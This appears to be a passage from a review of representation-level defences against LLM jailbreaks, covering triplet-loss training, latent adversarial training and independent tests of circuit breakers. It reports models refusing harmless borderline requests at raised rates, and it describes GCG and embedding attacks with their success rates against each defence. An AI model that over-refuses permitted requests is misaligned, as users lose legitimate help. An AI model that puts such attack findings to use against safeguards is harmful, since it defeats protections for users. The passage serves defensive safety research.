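Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that neither earlier loss explicitly separates the new harmful states from the new harmless ones. They use a triplet loss, which compares two distances. Let c be the average of the new harmful states in a batch, d a distance and m a margin. The losses for harmful and harmless text are

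$$R_{\text{harm}}=\max\big(0,\ d(h',c)-d(h',h)+m\big),\qquad R_{\text{safe}}=\max\big(0,\ d(h',h)-d(h',c)+m\big).$$

A new harmful state should be closer to the other harmful states than to its own old position, by at least the margin. If those distances are 2 and 5 and the margin is 4, the loss is 1. The loss falls to zero once the old position is 6 away, so moving the state further doesn't reduce the loss. A harmless state should stay closer to its old position than to the harmful group. Another term preserves the output probabilities on harmless text.

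Simko and colleagues trained one version on existing text, including jailbreaks. They trained another with an added module that learns to perturb hidden states so that the model gives harmful answers. This second version generates adversarial examples inside the network, so it isn't a pure substitute for adversarial training.

Tests on Llama 3 8B used a stronger variant of GCG and embedding attacks. For each request, the most harmful result from six settings of the embedding attack was kept. Two automatic judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, scored the answers.

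| Training | Stronger GCG, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breaking, released | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Representation Bending, released | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet loss with generated attacks | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

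The generated attacks produced little clear benefit here. Embedding attacks succeeded on two of 41 requests instead of five according to the StrongREJECT judge, but successes increased according to the HarmBench judge and in the stronger GCG test. Simko and colleagues also found that their Mistral-based models remained more vulnerable than their Llama-based ones.

The drop in GSM8K accuracy for Representation Bending is hard to reconcile with the original report. A 26-point loss on one of eight benchmarks would by itself lower the average by more than three points, but Yousefpour and colleagues reported an average loss of 1.2 points. The two groups may have prompted the models differently, or gains on other benchmarks may have offset part of the loss.

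### Targets from a pruned copy

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, pull hidden states toward a target instead of pushing them away from one. They study models that became less safe after further training in step-by-step reasoning. On the JailbreakBench benchmark, 33% of one Llama-based model's answers were harmful. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced this to 17–27%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 88% to 75–81%.

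They found that the models became safer after they removed units that matter for reasoning but not for safety. Removing units at random had no such effect. The pruned copy reasons poorly, but its hidden states on harmful requests can serve as a target:

$$R_{\text{align}}=\sum_l\big\|h'^{\,l}(x)-h^{\,l}_{\text{pruned}}(x+\text{safety reminder})\big\| .$$

A second loss term keeps the model's hidden states on reasoning problems from changing, and the terms are weighted on the schedule used in circuit breaking. The method, SafeReAct, uses harmful requests but no harmful answers or generated attacks. Li, Si and colleagues report that it made four reasoning models significantly safer without reducing their reasoning performance.

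*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) groups the hidden states at the end of a reasoning trace around learned centres for safe, unsafe and "rethink" traces. It combines this with reinforcement learning. The centres resemble the learned class points of the conditional entropy bottleneck.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training also works on hidden states, but it attacks them during training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a part f that turns the prompt x into hidden states and a part g that turns these into an answer. For each prompt, they find the perturbation δ within a size limit that makes a harmful answer ỹ most likely, then train the model to give a harmless answer y despite it:

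$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),y\big).$$

Circuit breaking sets a target for the model's hidden states, whereas latent adversarial training specifies only the answer and allows any hidden states that produce it. The latter method is a form of adversarial training, but it doesn't require searching for an actual jailbreak prompt.

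Training with perturbed embeddings and hidden states takes much less compute than searching for prompts. On Llama 2 7B, it took nine times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. On Llama 3 8B, the combined method reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% for refusal training alone. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

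Circuit breaking still needs less computation per update, because it adds only a pass through the frozen copy. By comparison, the implementation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) takes 16 attack steps to find each set of perturbations. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes making latent adversarial training more efficient by learning small changes to hidden states instead of retraining all the weights.

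Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that aiming perturbations at one fixed harmful answer exposes the model to too narrow a range of failures. They generate many perturbations at once, chosen to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of shifts the perturbations cause in a deeper layer. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two perpendicular ones give 2, so the objective rewards variety as well as size. They use this spectral objective on a hidden layer to generate attacks rather than to replace them.

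The table gives each model's average harmfulness score (0 to 100) over the seven attacks and the share of harmless borderline requests it refused.

| Model | Training | Average harmfulness score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| | Earlier latent adversarial training | 10.2 | 21.5% |
| | Varied perturbations | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% |
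| | Earlier latent adversarial training | 6.6 | 38.4% |
| | Varied perturbations | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| | Earlier latent adversarial training | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| | Varied perturbations | 5.3 | 4.2% |

Variety seems to matter more than the number of perturbations. In a separate test on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512. Chen and colleagues measured refusals on a benchmark and also trained on other requests from it, which may have helped to limit the refusals. They didn't compare their method with circuit breaking.

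### Independent tests and durability

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) concluded that the claims about embedding attacks in the original circuit-breaking paper, published a month earlier, "may be overestimated". Later measurements support this. Zou and colleagues reported 9.6% success for such attacks on Llama 3, whereas Simko and colleagues found 29.3% or 90.2%, depending on the judge. Part of the increase arose because Simko and colleagues kept the most harmful of six results for each request. A defence tested against a single attack setting can look strong or weak by luck, and the settings that worked best against circuit breaking weren't always the best against Representation Bending.

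The difference between the judges also matters for defences meant to make harmful answers incoherent. Simko and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge often counted an answer as harmful if it began by complying, even if the rest was nonsense. The 90.2% figure therefore overstates how often an attacker would get useful information, but even the lower figure is about three times the original.

Embedding attacks require access to the model's weights, so they matter most for models that anyone can download. People with the weights can also train the model further, and Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with Representation Bending can relearn harmful content if someone fine-tunes it on unsafe data.

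Circuit breaking also causes more unnecessary refusals than the first results suggested, a weakness that *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) notes. Zou and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary conversations, where the rate on Llama 3 rose only from 2.2% to 6.2%. Yousefpour and colleagues tested the released model on harmless requests that look suspicious, and it answered only 52.4% of them, while the original answered 92.0%. The released model did as well as the original on XSTest, another set of such requests, but Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their training data. A version that Yousefpour and colleagues retrained on other data answered 89.2% of the requests in their set, so the choice of harmless training examples probably accounts for much of the problem.
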